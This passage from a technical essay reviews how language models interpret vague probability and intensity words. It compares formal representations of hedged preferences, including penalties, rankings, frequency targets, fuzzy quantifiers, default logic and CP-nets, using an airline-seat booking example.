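### How closely language models match people

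*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 language models gave for 11 probability expressions with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled. Each model gave each expression a number from 0 to 100, ten times. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as well as much smaller ones.

On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave them similar numbers. They gave most expressions, including "unlikely" and "improbable", somewhat higher probabilities than people did. Their numbers for opposites also came closer to adding up to 100. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' averages add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people.

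The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. This is an error if the standard is the human average. But some people read "possible" as nearly 50%, and the models may be closer to them than the average is.

The models' answers also depend on what the sentence is about. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belém and others in which language models interpreted the same expression as a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People showed a much smaller bias in the same direction. An assistant might therefore give too little weight to "usually" when a user describes a habit to which the model assigns a low probability.

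Asking a model to explain its number usually made its answers steadier but increased the differences between models. In a few cases it made the answers worse. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and at least once 90%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, rated "almost certain" at 1% after estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number and asked for a word to describe that number, then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the starting number, Claude Sonnet 4.5's within 6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's within 15. Four models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than the expected error from answering "50" every time. Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited set of words, but this explains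 only a little of it. Perfectly consistent use of the words Haiku chose would have left an error of only about 2 points.

An assistant goes through the same two steps when it sees that a user took an aisle seat on eight of ten flights, writes "usually takes the aisle" in its notes, and later interprets that note. It can avoid the error by storing the count.

### From understanding a word to acting on it

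A model may give a sensible number for a word but not act in line with that number. Wallsten and Budescu make a related point about people: "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". A person can think of "usually" as a broad range until a decision requires a single value.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, found a gap of this kind in models that process both images and text. They had 203 people give 20,300 ratings of how accurately sentences with "few", "a few", "some", "many" and "a lot of" described pictures. They tested the models in several ways, including measuring how likely each model was to produce a sentence and asking it to rate the sentence's accuracy. These two measures did not match. When asked for ratings, two of the models accepted "some" regardless of how many objects the picture showed, but the number of objects did affect how likely they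 were to produce the word. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may be more consistent, but the result is a reason not to judge how an assistant uses "usually" by asking it to define the word.

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) measured how Claude Haiku 4.5 acted on vague instructions in a simulated workplace where three tasks share 100% of a role's time. The model read an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and called a software tool to set the new share. Tabach tried ten intensity words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and ran every prompt 30 times at each of two randomness settings, for 6,620 runs in all. When the instruction gave an exact number, the model set exactly that number, so the tool was not distorting the results.

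In the 300 runs with no stated current share and the lowest randomness setting, the ten words produced only five different medians: 45%, 50%, 60%, 65% and 70%. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". At the higher randomness setting, there were six medians. Tabach did not test a plain request for "more time on innovation", so 50% may be the model's default for any request for an increase. Tabach also did not test people, who might treat "slightly" and "marginally" as the same too.

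In most runs, the prompt did state the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. Tabach found that the starting share accounted for about 78% of the variation in the results, measured by rank, and the word for about 8%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the final share includes the starting share. Even if a program always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically", its results would depend mostly on the starting share.

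The sizes of the changes are better evidence that the starting share affected how the model interpreted the words. When innovation started at 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to a share about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. The difference was 5 points when it started at 50%, and all ten words led to 80% when it started at 75%. Some narrowing is reasonable, since only 25 points remain above 75%, but that is enough room to distinguish "slightly" from "drastically". At starting shares of 25% or less, the word mattered more than the starting share.

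At 89%, the model behaved erratically. With "slightly" and the other weaker words, it always made a small increase. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it never made any change, and typically replied that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" led to no change in 29 of 30 runs, while "drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30, though a user would hardly expect those two words to produce different results.

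Tabach tested only Haiku 4.5, which was also one of the less consistent models in the test by Petridis and colleagues, so a stronger model might separate the ten words better.

### Weights estimated from a sentence

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAP*, tested something closer to the strength of a preference. In their route planner, a language model reads a request and estimates two weights that add up to 1, one for the quality of the places on the route and one for keeping the distance short. A separate algorithm then finds the route. To test the estimates, they drew 1,000 pairs of weights at random in steps of 0.1 and had GPT-4o write a request for each pair without stating the numbers. Other models then estimated the weights from the requests.

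The models' estimates for the requests fell into roughly three levels. They varied little for true weights from 0 to 0.3, clustered around 0.5 for weights from 0.4 to 0.6, and again varied little from 0.7 to 1. OpenAI's o1 did best, with a similarity score of 90.8%, meaning its estimates were off by about 0.09 on average.

Simple strategies also score well. If all 11 possible weights are equally common, answering 0.5 every time scores about 73%. Sorting every request correctly into low, middle or high and answering 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 scores 90.9%, about the same as the best model.

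The models may have missed the finer differences because the requests did not express them. In one example, the true weight for quality was 0.9, and the request was to prioritise places with high ratings "as they are more important today". Most models gave 0.7. The wording does not distinguish 0.7 from 0.9, so a human reader could not have recovered the number either. Yuan and colleagues similarly note that "I am in a hurry" could justify a weight for distance anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9.

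Such an error can still change the route. With weights of 0.9 on quality and 0.1 on distance, one unit of quality is worth nine units of distance. With 0.7 and 0.3, it is worth only about 2.3, so the planner will skip a better museum to save a much shorter distance.

### How far the findings apply to "usually"

These experiments tested several kinds of words, and none of those on language models tested "usually" or "mostly".

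| What the experiment tested | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency words ("usually", "often") | Alstott and Jasbi; the Chemnitz students; Mosteller and Youtz; *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* | none |
| Probability words ("likely", "possible") | Mosteller and Youtz; Wallsten and Budescu | Petridis and colleagues |
| Words for amounts ("many", "some") | Alstott and Jasbi; Wong and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
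| Intensity words ("slightly", "drastically") | none | Tabach |
| Priorities expressed in a whole request | none | Yuan and colleagues |

The results for probability words probably carry over best to frequency words. Mosteller and Youtz found roughly the same set of averages for "likely", "probable", "often" and "frequent", each taken with its modifiers. A model that puts "likely" near the human average will therefore probably do the same for "often", but it may still misread what a particular user means.

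Tabach's percentages do not apply to "usually", because "slightly more" describes the size of a change and "usually" describes a share of occasions. The findings are more relevant to statements of strength such as "I slightly prefer the aisle". They are a reason to check whether an assistant treats "slightly" and "strongly" differently when it makes a booking, and whether it still does so when the fare is already close to the user's limit.

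To test "usually" directly, researchers could give an assistant the note "usually takes the aisle" and have it make 20 bookings with different surcharges and travelling companions, then repeat the bookings with "always", "sometimes" and no note. A model could define all three words correctly and still book 20 aisle seats for both "usually" and "always", because each booking is a separate choice between the aisle and another seat.

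## Representing a hedge as a weight, a ranking or a frequency

A designer who decides that "usually" means 70% in "I usually take an aisle seat" still needs a rule for how the assistant should use that number to compare seats. Several different rules fit the statement. At ordinary prices they often lead to the same bookings, so the designer may choose one without noticing.

Suppose the user has ten upcoming flights. Each has aisle and window seats left, and the window seats cost nothing extra. The surcharges for an aisle seat are $0, $0, $10, $10, $15, $20, $30, $45, $90 and $120.

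An assistant that treats an aisle seat as a hard constraint buys ten aisle seats for $340, including $210 for the last two. If it instead drops the preference whenever an aisle seat costs money, it takes only the two free ones. In *Valued constraint satisfaction problems*, Schiex, Fargier and Verfaillie (1995) argued against both approaches and proposed measuring how badly each solution violates the preferences, then choosing the one with the smallest violation.

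### Putting a price on a window seat

The most common measure is a weighted penalty. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, write it as follows:

minimise f₀(x) + Σ wᵢvᵢ(x), subject to hⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every hard constraint j

Here x is a plan, f₀(x) is its basic cost, such as the money spent, and vᵢ(x) is how much the plan violates preference i (0 if not at all). The weight wᵢ converts that violation into the units of the basic cost.

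For the aisle preference, v can be 1 for a window seat and 0 for an aisle seat. With a weight of $40, the assistant buys an aisle seat whenever it costs less than $40, which gives the user seven aisle seats for $85. Any weight between $30 and $45 leads to the same seven seats. A weight of $25 would lead to six and a weight of $60 to eight.

Violations can also come in degrees. For "ideally keep it under $300", v could be the number of dollars over the limit. Of the four flights at the start, B cost $320 with an aisle seat and C cost $290 with a window seat. If the assistant counts the fare itself and adds a $40 penalty for the window seat, C comes to $330 and B comes to $320 plus 20 times the weight on each dollar over the limit. The assistant therefore books B if that weight is below 50 cents and C if it is above. The booking depends on both this weight and the $40 penalty, neither of which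 the user stated.

Suppose the airline charges $50 for every aisle seat on the ten flights. With a $40 penalty, the assistant buys none, and a user who "usually" takes the aisle sits by the window all year. That is correct if the user values an aisle seat at $40, since the habit would then exist only because aisle seats have mostly cost less than that. But the formula doesn't include how often the user sits on the aisle, so the assistant can't notice that the habit has ended.

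Adding penalties together also implies exact exchange rates between preferences. Goel and colleagues take some of their problems from published nurse rosters, in which requests have weights of 1, 2 and 3, and translate these weights into "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers". With the original numbers, a roster that breaks three slight preferences is exactly as bad as one that breaks a single strong preference, though a nurse could sincerely use both phrases and still reject that trade.

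### Ranking preferences instead of weighing them

Violations can be combined in ways other than addition. In *Valued constraint satisfaction problems*, each violation has a value, and the designer chooses an operation to combine the values. The operation need only satisfy a few basic requirements, such as giving the same result in any order and never letting a further violation improve a plan. A plan that violates a hard constraint gets a special worst value, however good the rest of the plan is. When the operation is addition, the worst value is infinity, so a hard constraint is equivalent to a soft one with an infinite weight.

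If the designer replaces addition with the maximum, the assistant judges each plan only by its most serious violation. This needs an order of importance but no exchange rates. However, plans with the same most serious violation score the same, whatever their lesser violations, which *Semiring-Based CSPs and Valued CSPs* (Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues, 1999) discusses as the "drowning effect". Suppose a user cares most about flying direct, then about the aisle, then about the meal, and no direct flight exists. Every option now has the same most serious violation, so a one-stop flight with an aisle seat and a vegetarian meal scores no better than one with a middle seat and no meal.

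Taking the maximum has a computational advantage, because counting the same violation twice doesn't change the result. Many fast algorithms rely on this property, since they add constraints that the original ones already imply. Bistarelli and colleagues proved that the maximum is the only operation with this property, and that if there is any value between "fine" and "unacceptable", no operation with the property can also register every further violation. In tests on random problems with 16 variables, Schiex and colleagues found problems without the drowning effect far harder to solve, and concluded that "rationality seems expensive". An assistant comparing four flights can ignore this difference, but it may matter when planning a tour of ten cities.

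A lexicographic ranking avoids the drowning effect by moving on to the next priority when plans tie on the first, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter when the first is the same. Goel and colleagues write it as

lex min (V₁(x), V₂(x), …, V_K(x), f₀(x))

where V₁ adds up the violations in the top tier, V₂ those in the next, and so on, with the basic cost last. No improvement in a lower tier can make up for a loss in a higher one.

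On the ten flights, an assistant that ranks the aisle above cost buys all ten aisle seats for $340, and one that ranks cost above the aisle takes only the two aisle seats that cost nothing extra. Neither ranking produces seven aisle seats. Ranking the aisle first differs from a hard constraint only when a flight has no aisle seats left, because the assistant then accepts a window seat instead of reporting failure.

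Ranking an aisle seat above price implies that no saving would make up for a window seat, so the assistant would pay a $5,000 surcharge for the aisle. Such a ranking could fairly describe someone who avoids meat for ethical reasons and would rather pay more than eat it, but few people feel that way about seats. The main advantage of a ranking is that a user can probably say which of two preferences matters more without being able to put a price on either.

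Designers can soften a ranking by adding an allowance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a version in which the agent keeps every option within a set distance of the best result on the first objective, then picks among those by the second. If the assistant puts the aisle first but may fall three seats short of the maximum, it buys seven aisle seats for $85. If it puts cost first but may spend up to $100 more than the minimum, it makes the same purchase. When every aisle seat costs $50, the assistant that puts the aisle first buys seven for $350, and the one that puts cost first buys two for $100. The allowance therefore matters as much as the weight did, and the user has not stated it either.

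It is easy to make mistakes when turning a ranking into a single number. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains a language model to produce research ideas and scores each idea on five primary criteria and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. Taken literally, this rule gives 5 points to an idea that meets every criterion and 7 to one that fails only two primary criteria. Awarding 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one would preserve the intended order, because all four secondary criteria together would be worth less than one primary criterion.

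The same method works for seats as long as the penalty exceeds every surcharge. A penalty of $121 reproduces the aisle-first ranking on the ten flights, where no surcharge exceeds $120, but it would fail if an airline charged $150.

### Setting a frequency to reach

A frequency constraint takes "usually" more literally. Let xᵢ be 1 if the user gets an aisle seat on flight i and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be the surcharge. The assistant must then

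minimise Σ cᵢxᵢ, subject to (1/n) Σ xᵢ ≥ 0.7

With ten flights, it buys the seven cheapest aisle seats for $85, the same seats that the $40 penalty selected. When every aisle seat costs $50, it still buys seven, for $350.

Operations researchers study such problems as constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent makes a series of decisions and must keep a long-run average above or below some limit. A chance constraint looks similar, but it sets a minimum probability for an outcome, Pr(outcome) ≥ p. "Only book connections I have a 95% chance of making" is a chance constraint, and the assistant can apply it to a single trip by estimating the probability before booking.

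The assistant cannot check a frequency target on a single trip. After one flight, the user's share of aisle seats is either 0% or 100%, and both are compatible with a share of 70% over the year. To know whether another window seat is acceptable, the assistant needs a record of earlier flights. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh reached the same conclusion about commands in *A Computational Theory of Dispositions*. He took "stay away from bald men" to mean "stay away from most bald men", and defined obedience using a diary that lists each man, how bald he is and whether the person stayed away from him.

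An assistant with no record could choose the aisle with a probability of 70% on each booking. It would reach the target on average, but it would buy expensive seats as readily as cheap ones. The expected cost on the ten flights is 70% of $340, or $238, and the user would still get fewer than seven aisle seats about 35% of the time.

Even a perfect record is not enough, because the assistant doesn't know future prices. Suppose it takes every free aisle seat and uses its three permitted exceptions on the first three flights with a surcharge. It spends $85 on the other five seats if the highest surcharges come first, because it skips those of $120, $90 and $45, but $305 if the lowest come first, because it skips those of $10, $10 and $15.

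A more practical method is to keep an internal price. The assistant buys any aisle seat below, say, $40, raises that price if the share of aisle seats in the record falls under 70%, and lowers it if the share climbs well above 70%. At a price of $40, the assistant buys the same seven seats regardless of the order of the flights. The internal price acts as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the cost would fall if the target were slightly lower.

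A frequency target can therefore lead to the same choices as a penalty for years. But a penalty stays at the amount the user thinks an aisle seat is worth, while the internal price that a frequency target puts on an aisle seat rises as far as needed to maintain the share of aisle seats. If every aisle seat costs $50, the internal price has to go above $50.

Because such targets depend on past bookings, they are also harder to learn by trial and error. Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a decision into its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that the equation does not apply to ranked objectives and that earlier methods lacked theoretical guarantees. The target "Reach seven aisle seats, then keep the cost down"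 suggests one reason. Whether to pay for an aisle on the last flight depends on whether the user has already had seven, which the assistant cannot tell from the flight alone. Adding the running count to the information it considers removes this particular difficulty.

A minimum share has two other weaknesses. If an aisle seat is free on all ten flights, the assistant can meet the target with seven and has no reason to choose ten, though almost anyone who likes the aisle would prefer ten. A small penalty for each window seat fixes that. The assistant also makes the expensive flights the exceptions, when the user may have had holidays with their daughter in mind. A default rule with named exceptions handles that case better.

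The table compares what the assistant buys under each form.

| Form | Surcharges from $0 to $120 | Every surcharge $50 | What the form implies about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 10 seats, $340 | 10 seats, $500 | would rather not fly than sit elsewhere |
| $40 penalty | 7 seats, $85 | none | values each aisle seat at $40, however many they have had |
| Aisle ranked above cost | 10 seats, $340 | 10 seats, $500 | would pay anything for an aisle, but would still fly without one |
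| Cost ranked above aisle | 2 seats, $0 | none | likes the aisle but would not pay a dollar for it |
| 70% frequency target | 7 seats, $85 | 7 seats, $350 | wants to keep up the share whatever it costs |

For seats, the penalty is usually the more believable description, because people rarely set out to sit on the aisle 70% of the time. The share results from what they like and what it costs. A frequency target suits someone who has a share in mind, such as a user who has resolved to eat vegetarian at most meals for their health. That user may well want to keep to the resolution even if vegetarian meals become more expensive.

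### Treating "usually" as a curve

The 70% target is a strict cutoff, so seven aisle seats out of ten satisfy it and six do not. Zadeh replaced this kind of cutoff with a fuzzy quantifier, a curve that gives each proportion a degree of truth from 0 to 1. He argued that a statement such as "snow is white" contains an implicit "usually". To evaluate it, one scores how white each sample of snow is, averages the scores, and looks up on the curve how well that average fits "usually".

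Herrera, Herrera-Viedma and Verdegay (1996), in *Direct approach processes in group decision making using linguistic OWA operators*, use a simple curve with two cut-offs, a and b:

- Q(r) = 0 if the share r is below a
- Q(r) = (r − a) / (b − a) if r is between a and b
- Q(r) = 1 if r is above b

Suppose "usually" starts to apply at 30% and applies fully at 80%. Three aisle seats out of ten then satisfy it to degree 0, five to degree 0.4, seven to degree 0.8, and eight or more to degree 1.

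Zadeh's method can also deal with vague cases. "I usually take the aisle on long flights" leaves open which flights are long. The assistant can give each flight a degree of length and count it in proportion:

share = Σ min(longᵢ, aisleᵢ) / Σ longᵢ

Suppose the log holds two flights that are clearly long and two that count as half long, and the user sat on the aisle on every flight except one of the half-long ones. The aisle share of long flights is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 83%. A strict cut-off for "long" would give 100% if it excluded the half-long flights and 75% if it included them.

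The curve doesn't determine how much the assistant should spend. If the designer requires a degree of at least 0.8, the assistant has a 70% target again. The designer could instead decide that going from degree 0 to degree 1 is worth $200 to the user over the ten flights. Each aisle seat from the fourth to the eighth then adds $40 of value, and the assistant again buys seven for $85.

The results are stranger when every aisle seat costs $30. An assistant with a $40 penalty buys all ten. One that uses the curve buys none, because the first three seats add nothing and eight seats would cost $240 and add only $200 of value. The curve implies that a fourth aisle seat is worth more to the user than a first. That is unlikely for seats, though it could be true of someone trying to keep a resolution to eat vegetarian meals, for whom a few a year hardly count.

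The other weakness is that the curves mostly come from designers, not users. *Choquet-Based Fuzzy Rough Sets* (Theerens, Lenz and Cornelis, 2022) suggests an S-shaped curve for "most" that rises between shares of 30% and 90%. *The probatilistic Quantifier Fuzzification Mechanism F^A* (Díaz-Hermida, Bugarín and Losada, 2018) uses one for "at least about 80%" that starts to rise at 50%, so the phrase is true to degree 0.22 when three out of five students are Spanish. In an example from *On Quantified Linguistic Approximation* (Kowalczyk, 2013), a program with curves for seven quantity words describes a share of 66% as "few", which hardly any English speaker would accept. Curves built from people's own answers, like those from the Chemnitz students, are a safer starting point.

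### "Meet most of my criteria"

Fuzzy quantifiers are more useful when a hedge applies to a list of criteria. Suppose the user lists five for a flight (an aisle seat, a vegetarian meal, a fare under $300, arrival before dinner and a short layover) and asks the assistant to meet most of them. The ban on overnight flights remains a separate, hard constraint.

*On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* (Yager, 1988) introduced ordered weighted averaging, which gives a result between requiring every criterion and requiring only one. The assistant scores how well a flight meets each criterion, from 0 to 1, and sorts the scores from best to worst. It then multiplies each score by a weight determined by the score's position in that order, not by the criterion.

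The weights come from the curve for "most". With n criteria, the weight for position i is

wᵢ = Q(i/n) − Q((i−1)/n)

which is how much closer the flight comes to "most" when the number of criteria it meets goes from i − 1 to i. With the curve that rises from 0 at 30% to 1 at 80%, the five weights are as follows.

| Position | i/n | Q(i/n) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best met | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
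| Third | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 80% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Worst met | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The best-met criterion has no weight because meeting one criterion out of five is far from meeting "most" of them. The worst-met criterion has none because four out of five is already enough. Putting all the weight on the worst-met criterion would require a flight to meet every criterion, while putting it all on the best-met would require it to meet just one.

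Ordered weighted averaging and Zadeh's method can rank two flights differently even when both use the same curve for "most". Suppose one flight meets four criteria to degree 0.9 and misses the fifth completely, while another meets all five to degree 0.75. Ordered weighted averaging gives the first flight 0.9 and the second 0.75, so the first ranks higher. Zadeh's method averages each flight's scores before applying the curve. The averages are 0.72 and 0.75, which the curve converts to 0.84 and 0.90, so the second flight ranks higher.

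Yager's result seems closer to the request, since the first flight nearly meets four of the five criteria and the second fully meets none. Theerens and colleagues make a similar judgement about four basketball players, two of them clearly tall and two tall to degree 0.5. With their curve, "most of the players are tall" is true to degree 0.875 by Zadeh's method and 0.61 by Yager's, and they find the lower figure more natural. A designer can avoid the issue by scoring each criterion as yes or no, because the two methods then agree. Díaz-Hermida and colleagues report that most published methods for evaluating such statements behave implausibly in some cases.

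Because the weights depend only on position, the assistant ignores whichever criterion a flight meets worst. The user may not mind if that is the layover, but may go hungry for nine hours if it is the meal. A more general formula, the Choquet integral, can account for both position and importance by giving a value to every combination of criteria. Theerens and colleagues show that ordinary weighted averages and Yager's method are both special cases of it. But five criteria have 32 combinations, and only "none" and "all" have fixed values, so someone would have to supply the other 30. The assistant could more realistically ask the user which of the five criteria they would give up last.

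### Keeping several forms at once

The assistant often can't tell from ordinary trips which form is right. If the user books all ten flights alone and takes the seven cheapest aisle seats, a $40 penalty for non-aisle seats and a 70% target for aisle seats fit the log equally well. The assistant can assign each a probability and doesn't have to choose between them until they would lead it to recommend different seats.

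Suppose the assistant starts by giving the $40 penalty and the 70% target a probability of 50% each. The airline then introduces a flat $50 surcharge, and the user picks a window seat. Someone with the penalty would do this, say, 95% of the time, allowing for whims. Someone with the target would do it on about 30% of flights. The probability of the penalty therefore rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%, which is a larger change than ten bookings at ordinary prices would produce.

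When the assistant is unsure whether a preference is a hard constraint, such a mixture should give that possibility a large but finite penalty. With an infinite penalty, even a 1% probability that the user must have an aisle seat makes the expected penalty for a window seat infinite, so the assistant will buy an aisle seat at any price, as if it were certain. If a window seat is as bad as losing $500 for a user with a medical need and $40 for anyone else, a 1% chance of the need gives an expected penalty of $44.60, and the assistant declines to pay $50 for the aisle. A 10% chance gives $86, and it buys the aisle seat. An explicit prohibition such as "never book me overnight" can keep its infinite penalty.

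The chance that an option is unacceptable also grows with each hedged preference it fails to meet. In the probabilistic problems that Bistarelli and colleagues describe, each constraint has an independent probability of being real. If there is a 20% chance that the aisle seat is a strict requirement and a 50% chance that the vegetarian meal is, a flight with neither has a 60% chance of being unacceptable (1 − 0.8 × 0.5).

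Averaging the forms in the mixture into one discards information the assistant may need later. For fuzzy quantifiers, the average is always usable, since *Elliptical Distributions-Based Weights-Determining Method for OWA Operators* (2018) notes that a weighted average of such curves is itself a valid curve. Suppose the assistant thinks "mostly vegetarian" is equally likely to mean "more than half" or to follow the curve from 30% to 80%. A menu with 12 vegetarian meals out of 20 fits the first reading to degree 1 and the second to degree 0.6, so it scores 0.8 whether the assistant keeps both readings or stores only the averaged curve. But if the user then says that 12 is too few, an assistant that kept both readings can move most of its probability to the second, while one that stored only the average has no record of the separate readings to adjust.

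## Representing a hedge as a default rule with exceptions

Suppose the user tells the assistant, "Usually the aisle, the window on scenic routes, and whatever keeps us together when I fly with my daughter." The assistant can act on most of this without numbers. It can treat the aisle as a default rule, which applies unless something specific overrides it, and the other two clauses as exceptions that override it.

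### How a default rule works

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic for such rules. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), a default has three parts:

(γ : θ) / τ

The assistant must know that the prerequisite γ is true. The justification θ must be consistent with everything else it knows. If both conditions hold, it may draw the conclusion τ. Reiter's conclusions are beliefs, but the same form works for bookings. The aisle default is

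(flight : aisle) / aisle

or "if the user is taking a flight, and nothing known rules out the aisle, choose the aisle".

When the user asks for a flight to Madrid, the prerequisite is true. The assistant looks for anything that rules out an aisle seat, finds nothing and selects one. If it then learns that the aisle seats have sold out, the justification fails and it withdraws the choice, but it keeps the rule for the next flight. A logic is called non-monotonic if new information can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

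The second step relies on an absence of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there are none. That inference is safe only if the database is complete. An assistant that never checks who else is on the booking will likewise find no reason to choose a seat other than the aisle. The designer therefore has to decide which facts the assistant must look up before it applies the default.

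### When two rules conflict

Suppose the user is flying over the Alps. The aisle rule applies because this is a flight, and the window rule applies because the route is scenic. Whichever rule the assistant applies first blocks the other. In default logic, each set of conclusions that the assistant could consistently reach is an extension. This case has two extensions, one with the aisle seat and one with the window seat, and the rules so far give no reason to prefer either.

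A human assistant would choose the window because the window rule is more specific, covering only scenic flights while the general rule covers all flights. The textbook example of this specificity principle is Tweety the penguin. Birds usually fly but penguins don't, so anyone who knows that Tweety is a penguin should conclude that she doesn't fly.

As Delgrande and Schaub point out in *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Reiter's logic does not enforce this principle, so a designer has to build it in. One way is to write the exception into the justification of the general rule:

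(flight : aisle and not scenic) / aisle

On a scenic route the justification now fails, so only the window rule applies. A designer could instead keep both rules unchanged and give the window rule a higher priority.

An exception about seats shouldn't affect unrelated defaults. Penguins don't fly but still have wings, and a user who takes a window seat still wants a vegetarian meal. But some defaults depend on one another. If the user usually declines to pay for extra legroom because they can stretch a leg into the aisle, that reason no longer applies when they take a window seat.

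Specificity can't settle a conflict between the window rule and the daughter rule, since the daughter comes on some scenic flights and some dull ones. An agent can follow both rules if a window seat and the middle seat beside it are free. The rules conflict if the only free window seat has no free seat beside it and the only free adjacent pair is a middle and an aisle. Logicians call this pattern the Nixon diamond, after an example in which Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are usually pacifists, and Republicans usually are not.

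A sceptical reasoner draws neither conclusion, so a sceptical assistant would leave the choice of seats open and ask the user. A credulous reasoner works out every consistent set of conclusions and can then choose among them on other grounds, such as the daughter's age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the credulous approach as especially useful for practical decisions.

Some conclusions follow whichever of the conflicting rules is applied. For example, either choice of seats may require a fare that includes seat selection. The philosopher John Horty argues that such "floating" conclusions are acceptable when they are valuable compared with the harm of being wrong. The assistant could reasonably hold that fare for a day, but it should be slower to buy a non-refundable one, because the user might decide that no seat is worth the fee.

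In this case the user's wording settles the conflict, because "whatever keeps us together" puts sitting together above any type of seat. When the wording doesn't settle a conflict, a designer could borrow from law, where a higher-ranking law can override a lower-ranking one and a later law can override an earlier one. An explicit instruction would then outrank a habit inferred from the log, and today's message would outrank last year's note.

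Priorities are harder to apply when a conclusion takes several steps. Suppose the assistant guesses from a timetable that a flight will cross the Alps in daylight, which would make the window seat preferable. The instruction about scenic routes is firm, but the guess is uncertain. Under a "last-link" policy, the assistant compares only the final rules and chooses the window. Under a "weakest-link" policy, it compares the weakest step on each side, so it may choose the default aisle seat because the guess is uncertain. Weakest-link seems safer for seats, since a user whose flight crosses the Alps in the dark would give up the aisle without getting a view.

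### Preferences that hold other things being equal

The aisle default doesn't cover the case where no aisle seats are left. The assistant's choice then depends on whether the user prefers a window seat to a middle seat, and such comparisons usually hold only "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let x₁ and x₂ be two options for one feature, such as window and aisle. Let z be the circumstances in which the preference holds, and y any setting of the remaining features. Then x₂ is at least as good as x₁, given z, if

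(x₂, y, z) is at least as good as (x₁, y, z) for every y

If two bookings differ only in the seat, the one with the aisle seat is at least as good. The preference doesn't determine whether an aisle seat at $320 is better than a window seat at $290, because those bookings also differ in price.

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) combines such statements into a conditional preference network. The network records a preference for each feature, and an arrow connects the feature to any other that this preference depends on. A standard example is a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish.

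Suppose the user is open to different holiday destinations. They prefer short flights to long ones, and they like an aisle seat on long flights and a window seat on short ones.

| Feature | Depends on | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Flight length | nothing | short over long |
| Seat | flight length | if long, aisle over window; if short, window over aisle |

The assistant can rank all four combinations by changing one feature at a time:

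1. A short flight by the window beats a short flight on the aisle, by the seat preference for short flights.
2. A short flight on the aisle beats a long flight on the aisle, because only the length differs.
3. A long flight on the aisle beats a long flight by the window, by the seat preference for long flights.

After the second step, a short flight in the seat the user likes less ranks above a long flight in the seat they like more. The user never said that length matters more than the seat, but this follows from their two statements, and they may not have noticed.

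A single weight can't represent these preferences. A $40 bonus for the aisle favors the aisle on every flight, including short ones, where the user prefers the window. The designer could use two weights, such as $40 for the aisle on long flights and $15 for the window on short ones, but would need to get both amounts from the user. The network doesn't require any amounts.

Conditions can also involve several features. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) gives an example in which the preference for one feature depends on whether two others match. Similarly, a traveller might want a single ticket if the same airline flies both ways and separate tickets otherwise. An agent can't represent this preference by adding up separate scores for the outbound airline, the return airline and the ticket.

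In a network without loops, the assistant can find the ideal combination in time proportional to the network's size. It picks the best flight length, then the best seat for that length, and continues along the arrows. Comparing two arbitrary combinations is NP-hard even without loops, so no known method is fast in every case. An assistant will often have to make such comparisons, because airlines seldom offer the ideal flight. For four flights with a few features each, a computer can check every possibility.

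The more serious limitation is that a network can't represent how much a preference matters. If a user prefers the aisle to the window and a fare under $300 to a higher one, the network can't rank flight B ($320, aisle) against flight C ($290, window), because each is better in one respect.

The default rule "Book the aisle unless there is a reason not to" also leaves open whether a surcharge of $30 or $120 is a reason. If no surcharge counts, the assistant buys an aisle seat at any price, as it would under a hard constraint. If the designer adds "unless it costs more than $40", the assistant makes the same purchases as it would under the $40 penalty.

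### How well language models handle exceptions

A designer could give these rules to a logic program, but it is easier to put the user's sentence in a language model's prompt and rely on the model to apply it. Researchers have tested this ability mostly with generics such as "birds fly".

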